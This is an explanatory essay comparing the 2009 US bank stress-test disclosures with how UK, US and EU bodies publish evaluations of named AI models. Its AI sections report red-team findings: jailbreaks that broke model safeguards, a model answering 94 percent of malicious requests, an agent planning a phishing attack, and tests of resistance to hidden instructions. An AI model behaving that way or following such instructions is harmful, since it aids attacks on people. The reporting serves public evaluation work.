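# Should governments publish their evaluation results on individual AI models?

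## What bank stress tests and government AI evaluations are

A bank stress test is a supervisor's estimate of how much a bank would lose, and how much capital it would have left, in a specified severe downturn. A government AI evaluation is a public body's test of what harmful things an AI model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, or how well its protections prevent misuse. Both give a government information about a firm or its product that outsiders want and the firm may prefer to keep private. US bank supervisors faced the choice of whether to publish such information in 2009, during a financial crisis, and released each bank's results. Governments that test AI models have no settled practice for publishing results yet.

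### The stress test

Bank capital is funding that a bank gets from its owners, through shares and retained profits, and never has to repay. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can absorb more bad loans before its depositors are at risk.

Supervisors express capital as a ratio. The most closely watched, the common equity tier 1 ratio, is shareholders' equity (after some deductions) divided by the bank's assets. Each asset is weighted for risk, so a government bond counts for less than a credit-card loan.

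In the annual US stress test, the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate what an imaginary recession would do to each bank, based on data the banks report about their finances and risks (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, house prices fall by 30 percent, commercial property prices by 39 percent and share prices by 58 percent. The Fed projects each bank's losses, revenues, expenses and capital ratios over the next nine quarters. For the 32 banks in that year's test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected combined losses of nearly $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8 percent to 11.2 percent and then recover to 12.7 percent, against a required minimum of 4.5 percent.

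The Federal Reserve's *Appendix A* also has a table for each bank. The one for Ally Financial, a large car lender, starts with equity at 10.2 percent of $152.8 billion in risk-weighted assets, or about $15.6 billion. By early 2028, equity falls to 7.8 percent of $151.6 billion, or about $11.8 billion. Anyone can therefore see that the Fed estimates a recession of this kind would cost Ally roughly a quarter of its equity.

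Bank stress tests explore hypothetical conditions and are not predictions. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, called the 2009 test a "what-if" exercise. That test, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), was compulsory for the 19 largest US bank holding companies. It relied more on argument between banks and examiners than the present version does. According to *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Bernanke, 2009), the firms first submitted their own estimates of losses and earnings under two economic scenarios. Examiners checked these for missing information and over-optimistic assumptions, and changed loss rates where they disagreed. They then compared the banks by running statistical models on loan data that every firm had supplied in the same format. More than 150 staff from three agencies worked on the test for ten weeks, with access to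 records and managers that no outside analyst could get. The test still omitted some risks entirely, including liquidity.

### Why bank examinations stay secret

Publishing figures like these broke with long-standing practice. Supervisors ordinarily examine a bank by going through its books, questioning its managers and writing a candid report on its condition. The US Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request federal records, but its Exemption 8 lets agencies withhold anything contained in or related to the examination reports of financial institutions.

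According to the Department of Justice's guide to the act, courts have found two purposes behind the exemption. The main one is to prevent runs. Depositors who read a frank account of a bank's troubles may all try to withdraw at once, which can cause a bank to fail when it would otherwise have survived. The other is to keep bankers cooperating with examiners, since they would tell them less if competitors and the public could read the details. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, adds in *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act* that secrecy also lets examiners be blunt.

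The courts have read these rules very broadly, and have let agencies withhold records even on banks that no longer exist. When a bank causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, however, a 1991 statute requires the agency to release, on request, its inspector general's report on what happened. By then, a run on the bank is usually no longer a risk.

Examiners also give each bank a CAMELS rating, named after the initials of the six things it scores: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can find cash when it needs to) and sensitivity to market swings. On 4 December 2026, the FFIEC (2026), the council through which US bank regulators coordinate, announced the system's first comprehensive revision in 30 years. One stated aim was transparency, meaning clearer rating factors, and the announcement contains no plan to publish ratings. The OCC (2019),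 which supervises national banks, treats the ratings as its own property and warns that unauthorised disclosure may bring criminal penalties. Banks may not disclose even their own ratings. The FDIC, which insures deposits, reminded banks of this after some insurers began asking for CAMELS ratings before selling liability cover for directors.

US supervisors publish a large bank's stress-test results but keep its CAMELS rating confidential, probably partly because the two cover different things. A stress test estimates how a bank would fare in a hypothetical recession, which is the same for every bank tested. A CAMELS rating is a judgement on the bank's current condition, including its management. Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reports that banks want regulators to consider dropping the management rating entirely. Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make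 their secret ratings public* argues against the secrecy, citing research that better disclosure did not destabilise troubled banks in an earlier US banking crisis. It also argues that open ratings would make regulators more accountable.

### What an AI evaluation consists of

AI evaluators run a set of quite different exercises rather than a single test comparable to the Fed's recession scenario. Most are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when testers push it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, described the main types in February 2024. Its examples come from models far weaker than today's, but the designs still show how such testing works.

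The cheapest evaluation to run is a question set. The AI Safety Institute (2024) put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 60 percent between 2021 and 2023. The institute called such sets broad but shallow, useful mostly for showing where to look more closely. The closer look is done by red-teaming, in which specialists in a field probe what the model knows and try to get past its safeguards.

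A model can answer microbiology questions well without making anyone more dangerous, because the same facts may be available through a web search. Uplift studies therefore measure how much better a person, typically a novice, does at a harmful task with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. The early British results were mixed. Models and web search often gave much the same information, but a model could also coach a user and troubleshoot, though it was frequently wrong. Some of that work fell short of a proper uplift study. For cyberattacks, the institute and the security firm Trail of Bits broke an attack into discrete tasks and had experts judge the model's performance on each, with no comparison group of people working unaided.

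Agent tasks test what a model does when it can act on its own, with a browser and other tools. In one demonstration by the research group METR, testers gave an agent only the instruction to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent planned a phishing attack, researched the student accurately and wrote the email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from.

Safeguard evaluations measure how well a model's protections stop harmful use, regardless of what the model could do without them. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that basic prompting immediately broke the protections of the models it tested, and that more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours. The same model can have a strong safeguard result and a worrying capability result, so a reader who sees only one of them may badly misjudge the model.

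### Who does the testing, and by what right

AISI is part of a British government department and says it is not a regulator. It gives companies feedback but leaves release decisions to them, and it does not aim to declare any system safe. It tests only some models, and in 2024 it chose them by their likely risk, using rough indicators such as the computing power used in training. Its access to unreleased models has depended on developers' voluntary cooperation. The largest developers agreed to work with governments on testing around the time of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley.

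Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024 it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which were also voluntary. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. That autumn the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's,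 and says it has stopped publishing its reports.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of these bodies whose evaluations are backed by law. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, it may evaluate a general-purpose model to check that the provider is complying with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act as adopted delayed these fines until August 2026, so the power to impose them is very new.

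Government testers hardly need a developer's permission to evaluate an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and the developer can't recall them afterwards. With closed models, AISI and CAISI are in a weaker position than any bank supervisor. A developer working under a voluntary agreement could let the agreement lapse if it disliked what they published, whereas a bank that dislikes what the Fed publishes about it still has to hand over its data the next year.

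### What "publishing the results" can mean

People who argue about publication often have different things in mind. They may mean the finding, the score, the method or the test items. For those 101 microbiology questions, the finding is that models had become much better at microbiology in two years. The score is the number behind that finding, which rose from 5 percent to 60 percent. The method is how the testers arrived at the score, for instance how many attempts a model had at each question, what tools it could use and who graded the answers. The test items are the questions themselves. The institute published the finding and a rounded score but did not publish the questions.

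In bank stress tests, the rough equivalent of a finding is that large banks could keep lending through a recession, and Ally's 7.8 percent is a score. The Fed's models are the method, and the recession scenario is the closest thing to a test item. The Fed and AISI differ in how much they disclose about methods and test items. The Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish its model documentation and scenarios every year and to take public comment on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. Its board adopted the reforms in September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026). In its 2024 statement, AISI kept details of its methodology confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. It promised to publish only a selection of results, leaving out anything proprietary, sensitive or bearing on national security.

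Releases also differ in whether they identify the bank or model. A named release ties a result to an identified bank or model, as Ally's table does. For AI, this is model-level publication. An anonymised release gives individual results under labels such as "Model A". This protects a developer only as long as readers cannot guess which model is its own, and the small number of leading developers makes guessing easier. An aggregate release combines all the results, as in the $708 billion figure for all 32 banks. Whether to name a model is a separate choice from how much to publish. A government could name a model and publish one sentence about it, or publish full scores for several models and name none.

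A government's publication also differs from a developer's own safety report (often called a system card), which AI companies commonly issue with a new model. The developer picks the tests, runs most of them and decides what to publish. Some of these reports include a passage on what a government tester found, but readers cannot tell what the company left out. The loss estimates that banks submitted in 2009 were much like these reports, and examiners made numerous corrections to the estimates after detailed conversations with managers.

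Whether governments should publish their findings about individual AI models by name depends on how one weighs public accountability, the credibility of the results, the danger that some true findings would help attackers, the reputational pressure publication puts on developers, and the risk that readers mistake a score for proof that a model is safe.

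## The 2009 decision to publish results bank by bank

### The uncertainty of early 2009

At the start of 2009, nobody knew how much more the large US banks would lose. Estimates ran from a few hundred billion dollars to about $2 trillion, according to Tim Clark, one of the main designers of the Fed's stress tests, in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2022). Losses at the upper end might have wiped out the capital of the whole banking system. Citigroup had lost tens of billions of dollars on exposures its senior managers had not known about, and Clark recalled that banks no longer trusted their own figures, let alone one another's.

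The economy was also getting worse. *Bank Capital, Phase 2* (Clark, Kabaker and Sachs, 2018), an account by three officials who worked on the rescue, reports that output fell at an annual rate of 8 percent in the last quarter of 2008 and that employers cut more than 700,000 jobs in January 2009 alone. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York was privately projecting that banks might be as much as $290 billion short of capital if the economy weakened further, and up to $684 billion in an extreme case.

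In October 2008 Congress created a $700 billion rescue fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The Treasury used it to put capital into nearly 700 lenders by buying preferred stock, which pays a set dividend and ranks ahead of common shares. Investors expected the banks to have to pay this money back, so they came to see it as more like a loan than a lasting cushion against losses. They also feared that the government might nationalise the weakest banks and wipe out anyone who had just bought shares in them.

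The new Obama administration announced the stress test on 10 February 2009, together with the Capital Assistance Program, under which the Treasury promised to supply any capital a tested bank needed but could not raise from private investors. The Treasury would buy preferred stock that could convert into common shares at a fixed price, slightly below the bank's share price on 9 February. Conversion might reduce existing shareholders' stake in the bank, but the fixed price let them estimate by how much.

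John Dugan, who took part in the programme as Comptroller of the Currency, the head of the OCC, said in *The Stress Test Program One Year Later* (2010) that the announcement at first "actually increased uncertainty and made things worse", because the test took almost three months and officials said little in the meantime. The press speculated about which banks would survive, and analysts ran their own versions of the test on poor data. Some financial shares fell to record lows during the wait. The economy was also deteriorating, so it is hard to know how much of that fall the test caused.

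### The dispute inside the Federal Reserve

Supervisors could legally keep the results secret, and had been in the habit of doing so for decades. Daniel Tarullo (2010), then a Fed governor, said in his speech *Lessons from the Crisis Stress Tests* that Fed officials argued at length over whether to publish figures for each bank. Some feared serious harm to the weaker banks.

Clark and colleagues describe these debates as contentious and list further objections. Publishing might draw attention to weak banks and start the runs that the test was supposed to prevent, or even show that all the banks were weaker than people assumed. Officials also worried that if they declared a bank short of capital and then left it open, investors could take the shortfall to mean that the bank was insolvent. Some supervisors disliked the precedent, because outsiders who had seen one set of results would expect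 to see the next.

The argument for publishing was that nobody would believe a bare assurance. Many observers already expected a whitewash, and a sketch on *Saturday Night Live* showed Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner giving every bank a pass. Without enough detail to do their own analysis, investors would keep suspecting that the government had adjusted the figures to make the banks look better. Clark told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that credibility was the Fed's main goal, and that the staff did not know what the results would be. He advised future officials to say that they are testing to reduce uncertainty, and never that they are testing to inspire confidence, because they cannot know beforehand whether the findings will be reassuring.

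According to Clark and colleagues, most of the sceptics eventually changed their minds, and Bernanke and the Fed's board decided to publish the results in detail. That account, written nine years later, makes publication sound planned from the start. But *Stressed*, published in the trade magazine American Banker in late April 2009, reported that only four weeks earlier the Treasury had said it would not release specific results. V. Gerard Comizio, a former government banking lawyer, told the magazine that the reversal "doesn't give the appearance of a considered decision". The decision to publish may therefore have been made quite late and under pressure.

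The release was orderly. On 24 April the Fed published a paper on its methods. The Federal Reserve's *Board publishes white paper on process and methodologies employed by federal banking* (2009) described the paper as an aid to analysts interpreting the coming results. Bank executives learned their own results privately the same day and were under orders not to reveal them, the Los Angeles Times' *Federal officials privately issue banks' 'stress tests' results* reported. Outsiders therefore had nearly two weeks to argue about the assumptions before they could see which banks had benefited from them. On 6 May the agencies explained how they would size each bank's buffer, and they published the results at 5 p.m. on 7 May, after the stock market had closed.

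### What the supervisors published and withheld

The test's baseline scenario followed the consensus of professional forecasters. In the "more adverse" scenario, output fell by 3.3 percent and unemployment averaged 8.9 percent in the first year. Unemployment then rose to 10.3 percent, and house prices dropped by about 30 percent over two years. Supervisors gave each of these variables roughly a 10 to 15 percent chance of turning out worse than the scenario assumed.

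In the adverse case, the 19 banks would have lost about $600 billion over 2009 and 2010. Bernanke noted that this implied losses of 9.1 percent on their loans, more than in any two-year period since 1920, including the worst years of the Depression.

Each bank had to meet two capital thresholds at the end of 2010 in that scenario. Tier 1 capital, which counts common equity and some kinds of preferred stock, had to be at least 6 percent of risk-weighted assets. Tier 1 common capital, which excludes preferred stock, had to be at least 4 percent. A bank projected to fall below either threshold had to raise the difference in advance. These banks already met the legal minimums, and no US supervisor had previously used a hypothetical recession to make banks raise capital.

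Ten of the 19 banks fell short, by a total of about $75 billion. They had needed $185 billion as of the end of 2008, but supervisors credited them with $110 billion that they had since raised, contracted to raise or, to a lesser extent, earned beyond the original estimates. Bank of America had the largest gap, at $33.9 billion, followed by Wells Fargo at $13.7 billion and the car lender GMAC at $11.5 billion. These three accounted for almost four-fifths of the total. PNC needed only $0.6 billion, and nine banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, needed nothing. GMAC had by far the largest gap relative to its size, at 6.4 percent of its assets, compared with about 1.5 percent for Bank of America.

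The release also gave each bank's estimated losses by type of loan and the resources it had to absorb them. But the supervisors published figures only for the adverse scenario, not the baseline. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Stress Testing and Shoring Up Bank Capital* (2009) asked for the baseline results too. The panel, which Congress had set up to oversee the rescue, hired two outside risk experts, Eric Talley and Johan Walden, to examine the method. They judged the Fed's model reasonable and conservative, but they could not rerun the test or try other assumptions because the Fed had not published enough about how it tailored the calculations to each bank. They also had doubts about the data the banks had supplied.

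Banks with a capital shortfall had 30 days to produce a plan and until 9 November to carry it out. The Federal Reserve (2009) reported that the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity by that date. About $39 billion came from issuing new shares or other eligible securities and $9 billion from selling businesses or assets. Another $23 billion came from converting preferred stock into common stock, which gave the banks a better kind of capital but no new money.

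Nine of the ten met their targets. GMAC could not, and the Treasury covered its shortfall through a separate programme for the car industry. No bank drew on the Capital Assistance Program.

### Tarullo, Dugan and the move to annual publication

A year later, two of the officials involved agreed that publication had worked and disagreed about doing it again. Tarullo gave three reasons why the results had reassured investors:

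- Most investors found the results credible, partly because supervisors had published their assumptions and methods, and partly because different banks got different verdicts.
- Uncertainty was so high beforehand that some investors feared the worst, and the results told them that the largest banks' needs were manageable even in a severe recession.
- The Treasury stood ready to provide capital to any bank that could not raise it privately.

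Only the first of these reasons concerns the quality of the disclosure. The other two depended on the state of the markets in 2009 and on a large amount of public money.

Tarullo still thought regular publication deserved consideration. Outside scrutiny could improve the supervisors' methods, and investors would have better information about loan portfolios that are very hard for them to value. He acknowledged that in calmer times, with no public capital on offer, news that a major bank had a shortfall might do needless damage, especially if investors focused on a single number. But he suspected frequent releases would be less dangerous than rare ones, because each would contain fewer surprises.

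He also described two more cautious options. Supervisors could publish their methods but no bank's results, and require banks to disclose more about themselves. Or they could publish only combined results, as Japan's Financial Services Agency did after its special inspections in 2002 and 2003. Those inspections seemed to raise confidence in Japanese banks, although investors could not tell from combined figures which banks were weak.

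Dugan spoke three weeks after Tarullo and opposed routine disclosure. He argued that a stress test is an imperfect exercise about an uncertain future, and that publishing bad results could cause the loss of confidence that supervisors exist to prevent. He thought two unusual conditions outweighed this risk in 2009. The public was extremely uncertain about the banks, and TARP money was available for any bank that could not raise enough capital from private investors. Without that money, he said, publishing individual results would have been "very risky and very possibly counterproductive". He expected future tests to be confidential, with rare exceptions.

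So the two men differed mainly over how much depended on the public money, which Dugan considered close to essential and Tarullo considered one cause among several. Tarullo also thought that regular publication might reduce the danger in other ways.

In the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, its main response to the crisis, Congress required the Fed to test the largest banks every year and publish a summary of the results. Lawmakers drew on the experience of 2009, according to a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2012). On 13 March 2012 the Fed again released results for 19 institutions. *Next Year's Stress Tests to Cover Second Quarter Instead of First* (Gulino, 2012) reported that forthcoming rules would also require the banks to disclose stress-test results themselves. Another speech, published by the Federal Reserve (2025), described firm-specific results as the most important of the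 disclosures that began in 2009.

Dugan's fear has not come true so far. The Fed has kept publishing results for named banks without a standing offer of public capital, and its releases have not set off runs on the banks it tested. This is weaker evidence against his argument than it seems, because the banks have held much more capital since the crisis and the results have seldom contained very bad news. In the 2026 test, the banks' combined capital ratio stayed above twice the required minimum.

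### What investors learned from the results

Officials who ran a programme are not the best judges of whether it worked. Share prices offer an independent check, because investors usually revalue a bank as soon as they learn something new about it. In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) used share prices to examine whether the 2009 test gave investors new information. All three worked at the New York Fed, so they were not entirely outsiders either.

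The method they used, an event study, compares what a share did around a piece of news with what it would normally have done. They first estimated how each bank's share price usually moved with an index of financial shares, using data from July 2006 to June 2007, before the crisis. The abnormal return on a given day is then

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

where R is the return on the bank's shares, M is the return on the index, and a and b are the values estimated for that bank. They added up these returns over three trading days around each of four events. The study covered 18 of the 19 banks, because GMAC had no publicly traded shares.

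The table gives the average abnormal return in percent. In each cell, the first figure weights all banks equally and the second weights them by market value.

| Event in 2009 | Banks later found to have a gap | Banks later found to have none |
|---|---|---|
| Test announced, 9–11 February | −1.2 / 1.2 | −1.3 / −0.4 |
| Terms clarified, 23–25 February | 24.6 / 16.8 | 1.9 / −0.1 |
| Method published, 23–27 April | −3.9 / 2.4 | 3.2 / 0.5 |
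| Results published, 6–8 May | 12.8 / 10.1 | 3.1 / −2.2 |

The largest movement in share prices came over three days in late February, more than two months before anyone outside the banks and agencies had seen a result. On those days the Treasury set out the terms on which it would supply capital, and Bernanke told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks formally. This news mattered only to banks that were likely to need capital, and only their shares jumped, so investors must have worked out fairly well which banks were weak without the government's help.

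Investors knew less about how weak each bank was. Shares of the banks with capital shortfalls rose again when the results came out, probably because investors had expected worse. The consensus forecast for the total shortfall was $100 billion to $200 billion, and the actual figure was $75 billion.

To test this, Peristiani and colleagues needed to estimate how large a gap investors had expected at each bank. They used the jump in the bank's share price in late February, reasoning that the banks that gained most from the government's reassurances were the ones investors thought most likely to need them. After controlling for this jump, they found that banks with larger gaps had significantly lower returns when the results came out. Without this control, the gaps explained almost none of the differences in returns between banks. They conclude that investors already knew which banks would fall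 short and learned from the government how large the gaps were.

That second finding is less certain than the first because it rests on 18 banks and an indirect measure of expectations. The pre-crisis data may also have understated how sharply weak banks' shares moved with the market by 2009, in which case some of the "abnormal" gains were ordinary responses to the market. The pattern in the table is large enough that it probably holds despite these problems.

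On average, the fears for the weaker banks did not come true. But the next fifty largest listed banks, which were not tested, had abnormal losses of 3 to 5 percent around the time the method was published. The study suggests that the method may have shown investors how those banks would fare under the same test.

Later tests add to the evidence that published results give investors new information. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, pointed out that averaging price changes across banks can hide a strong reaction, because gains at some banks cancel out losses at others. They measured the size of price movements regardless of direction, and found that both these movements and trading volumes were unusually large when the Fed released results. The effect seemed greater for riskier and more indebted banks. They found no sign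 that the published tests had led private analysts to do less research of their own.

*Supervisors as Information Producers* (Petrella and Resti, 2013) studied the European Banking Authority's 2011 test of 90 banks. European investors could not predict the results and reacted to the detailed figures, so they seem to have known less beforehand than American investors did in 2009.

### Disclosure and the promise of public money

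None of these studies can show that publication alone calmed the markets in 2009. The results came with a promise of public capital for any bank that needed it, and no comparable group of banks had its results published without that promise. The Yale case study *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C* (Ross, Rhee and Metrick, 2015) classes the stress test under guarantees and capital infusions, which fairly describes much of what investors were responding to.

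The prices of credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, help a little in separating the effect of the results from that of the government's promises. Bondholders had good reason to care whether the government would nationalise a bank, but less reason to care about the price at which its new shares would dilute the old ones. In late February the cost of insuring the debt of banks with gaps fell by 0.29 to 0.45 percentage points relative to the other tested banks, so Peristiani and colleagues infer that the reassurance about nationalisation accounted for part of the market's relief. When the results came out, the relative cost fell by a further 0.59 points. This was the larger fall, even though share prices had moved most on the government's promises. It suggests that the results had some effect of their own, although by then the public money had been on offer for ten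 weeks.

The promise of public capital also made it safer for supervisors to publish honest results and easier for investors to believe them. Clark told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that without the money the test's credibility would have been "massively undermined", because supervisors would have found it much harder to accept the results whatever the consequences. Officials who have no means of saving a bank have a strong reason to soften a result that might destroy it, and investors know this.

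Clark also remembered some encouraging signs in the markets and the economy before the results appeared. The results were better than investors had feared. Had the total shortfall been $400 billion, publishing them in the same way might have caused the panic that the sceptics at the Fed had predicted.

### The conditions that helped disclosure work

Four features of the 2009 programme probably did the most to make publication useful rather than harmful:

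1. **Compulsory participation.** Every US-owned bank holding company with more than $100 billion in assets had to take part. A weak bank could not stay out, and no bank could get ahead of the release by announcing only the flattering parts of its results.

2. **One comparable measure.** Supervisors applied the same scenarios and the same two thresholds to every bank at the same time, and expressed any shortfall in dollars. Investors could compare the banks directly, and supervisors could challenge a bank whose estimates looked out of line with the rest. The price, as Dugan pointed out, was that a uniform test could not be closely fitted to the peculiarities of each bank.

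3. **A remedy ready for those who fell short.** A bank with a gap knew how much capital it needed, had six months to find it and could turn to the Treasury if private investors refused. Anyone reading about the gap knew this as well, so bad news about a bank came with a credible account of how the bank would recover.

4. **Readers able and motivated to act.** Investors had money at stake and the skill to interpret the figures, and had already done much of the analysis themselves. They could revalue a bank the next morning, and within six months they had helped to provide most of the capital that the test had found to be missing.

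## What governments publish about AI models and what they withhold

In 2009 investors received the same kind of figures for all 19 banks on the same evening. No government has released anything comparable about AI models. Testers choose which models to report on and which subjects to cover, and their choices have changed several times since 2024. Britain at first published results without naming the models, but now names them. The United States began by naming American models, but since 2025 its reports on individual models have all been about Chinese ones. The European Union has the strongest legal powers but appears to have published no results.

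### Britain's move from anonymous to named results

AISI first applied its policy of publishing only a selection of results in May 2024, when it released findings on five large language models identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Several of them answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. The models struggled with cybersecurity problems set for university students, and basic attacks got past the safeguards of all five. Readers learned that weak safeguards were common across the industry but could not tell which company's were weakest, so no company had to answer for its own result.

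Six months later AISI and its American counterpart began to name models. They published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and another on OpenAI's o1 in December. Both reports covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the first also covered safeguards. The two institutes tested each model before its release, with the developer's cooperation, but published their findings some weeks after the release. They also listed each model's scores beside those of named rivals, so a buyer could use government figures to compare Anthropic's models with OpenAI's.

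AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 mostly returned to combined results. It used tests of more than 30 models over two years to show how quickly capabilities were rising in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. A minister deciding how urgently to act would probably learn more from these trends than from any single score, but they would be of little help to a hospital choosing between two models.

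UK AISI named models again in 2026. In a July analysis, it identified two closed models from April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as showing some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. The analysis also covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On the institute's narrower cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The institute wanted defenders to act before the capabilities of the best closed models became available without the same safeguards. Defenders need model names to follow that advice, because if they know that the best downloadable model is about four months behind a particular closed one, they can estimate how much time is left. AISI has also published a report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

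AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 but had published reports naming far fewer. Someone who finds no AISI report on a model cannot tell whether the institute never tested it or found something too sensitive to release.

### American reports on Chinese models

The joint report on o1 is the last item on NIST's list of the centre's news that evaluates an American model for its own sake. A new administration took office the following month. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations of frontier models" from China. The instruction, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) later quoted in a letter, was specifically about whether the models censored their answers or repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

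NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, describes CAISI's first report, which compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Under a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The report also covered costs and download numbers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as clear evidence that "American AI dominates".

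In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI named the American models it used for comparison, which were OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, and gave every model's score on eight benchmarks. Kimi K2 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 and Opus 4 on both cyber benchmarks but narrowly beat all the American models on one of the two mathematics benchmarks. It agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when testers asked in Chinese and 7 percent when they asked in English.

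The next report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out in May 2026. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI judged the model the most capable Chinese one it had assessed. CAISI also found it cheaper to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

In all these reports, American models appear only as the standard of comparison. Political priorities partly explain this, but the centre also needs American developers' agreement to test their closed models before release, while it can test China's open-weight models without permission. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)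 reported that the government signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's list includes no evaluations of those three companies' models.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. The pause was to last while agencies carried out EO 14409, which President Trump had signed a week earlier. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

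The Journal's sources linked the decision to growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. They also described a dispute over who should be in charge. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group of agencies work that CAISI was already doing. It is hard to tell how much the security concerns and the dispute each contributed to the pause. The order does not ban publication.

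Some accounts of the halt overstate how much CAISI had published before it. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credits the centre with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations". NIST's list has fewer than ten reports on named models, even including those published after the halt. The figure of forty probably counts evaluations CAISI had completed, most of which it never released. By June 2026 it had published five reports on named models, including the two joint ones from 2024, or about one for every eight evaluations.

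### What CAISI published after the halt

In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Yet NIST had posted three more assessments since June. CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July. Its joint assessment with AISI of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out six days later, and another of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed that model's release on 14 August.

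All three subjects are Chinese models whose developers have published the weights or promised to. Either the pause never applied to such models or officials lifted it for them after about five weeks. The Associated Press's description fits the autumn better than the summer, because NIST lists only guidance documents after GLM-5.3, up to early December. One is a draft on how to measure uplift, open for comment until February 2027. So CAISI still publishes advice on how to test models, but it seems to have stopped publishing its own test results.

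The halt did not keep American scores out of public view either. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results for three leading American models. These are some of them, in percent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into working attacks) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
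| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

More than a month after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop reporting on models, it published a comparison of three American models' ability to write software exploits. To measure the most the models could do, CAISI tested versions with some safeguards switched off. The public versions keep those safeguards on. The government's figure for Mythos Preview is in the appendix of a report on a Chinese competitor.

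CAISI also combined the benchmarks into a single scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates how hard the questions are and how able the test-takers are. On this scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. For example, a model that solves a task 20 percent of the time (odds of 1 to 4) would then solve it about 71 percent of the time (odds of 10 to 4). By this measure, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 in general ability and Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. AISI reached much the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's cyber ability.

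The report also gives results on safeguards and on agent security, which is how well a model resists hidden instructions, in an email for example, meant to turn it against its user. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that were openly about cybercrime but never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step. CAISI warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards anyway. In biology, CAISI measured how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct. It kept the questions private.

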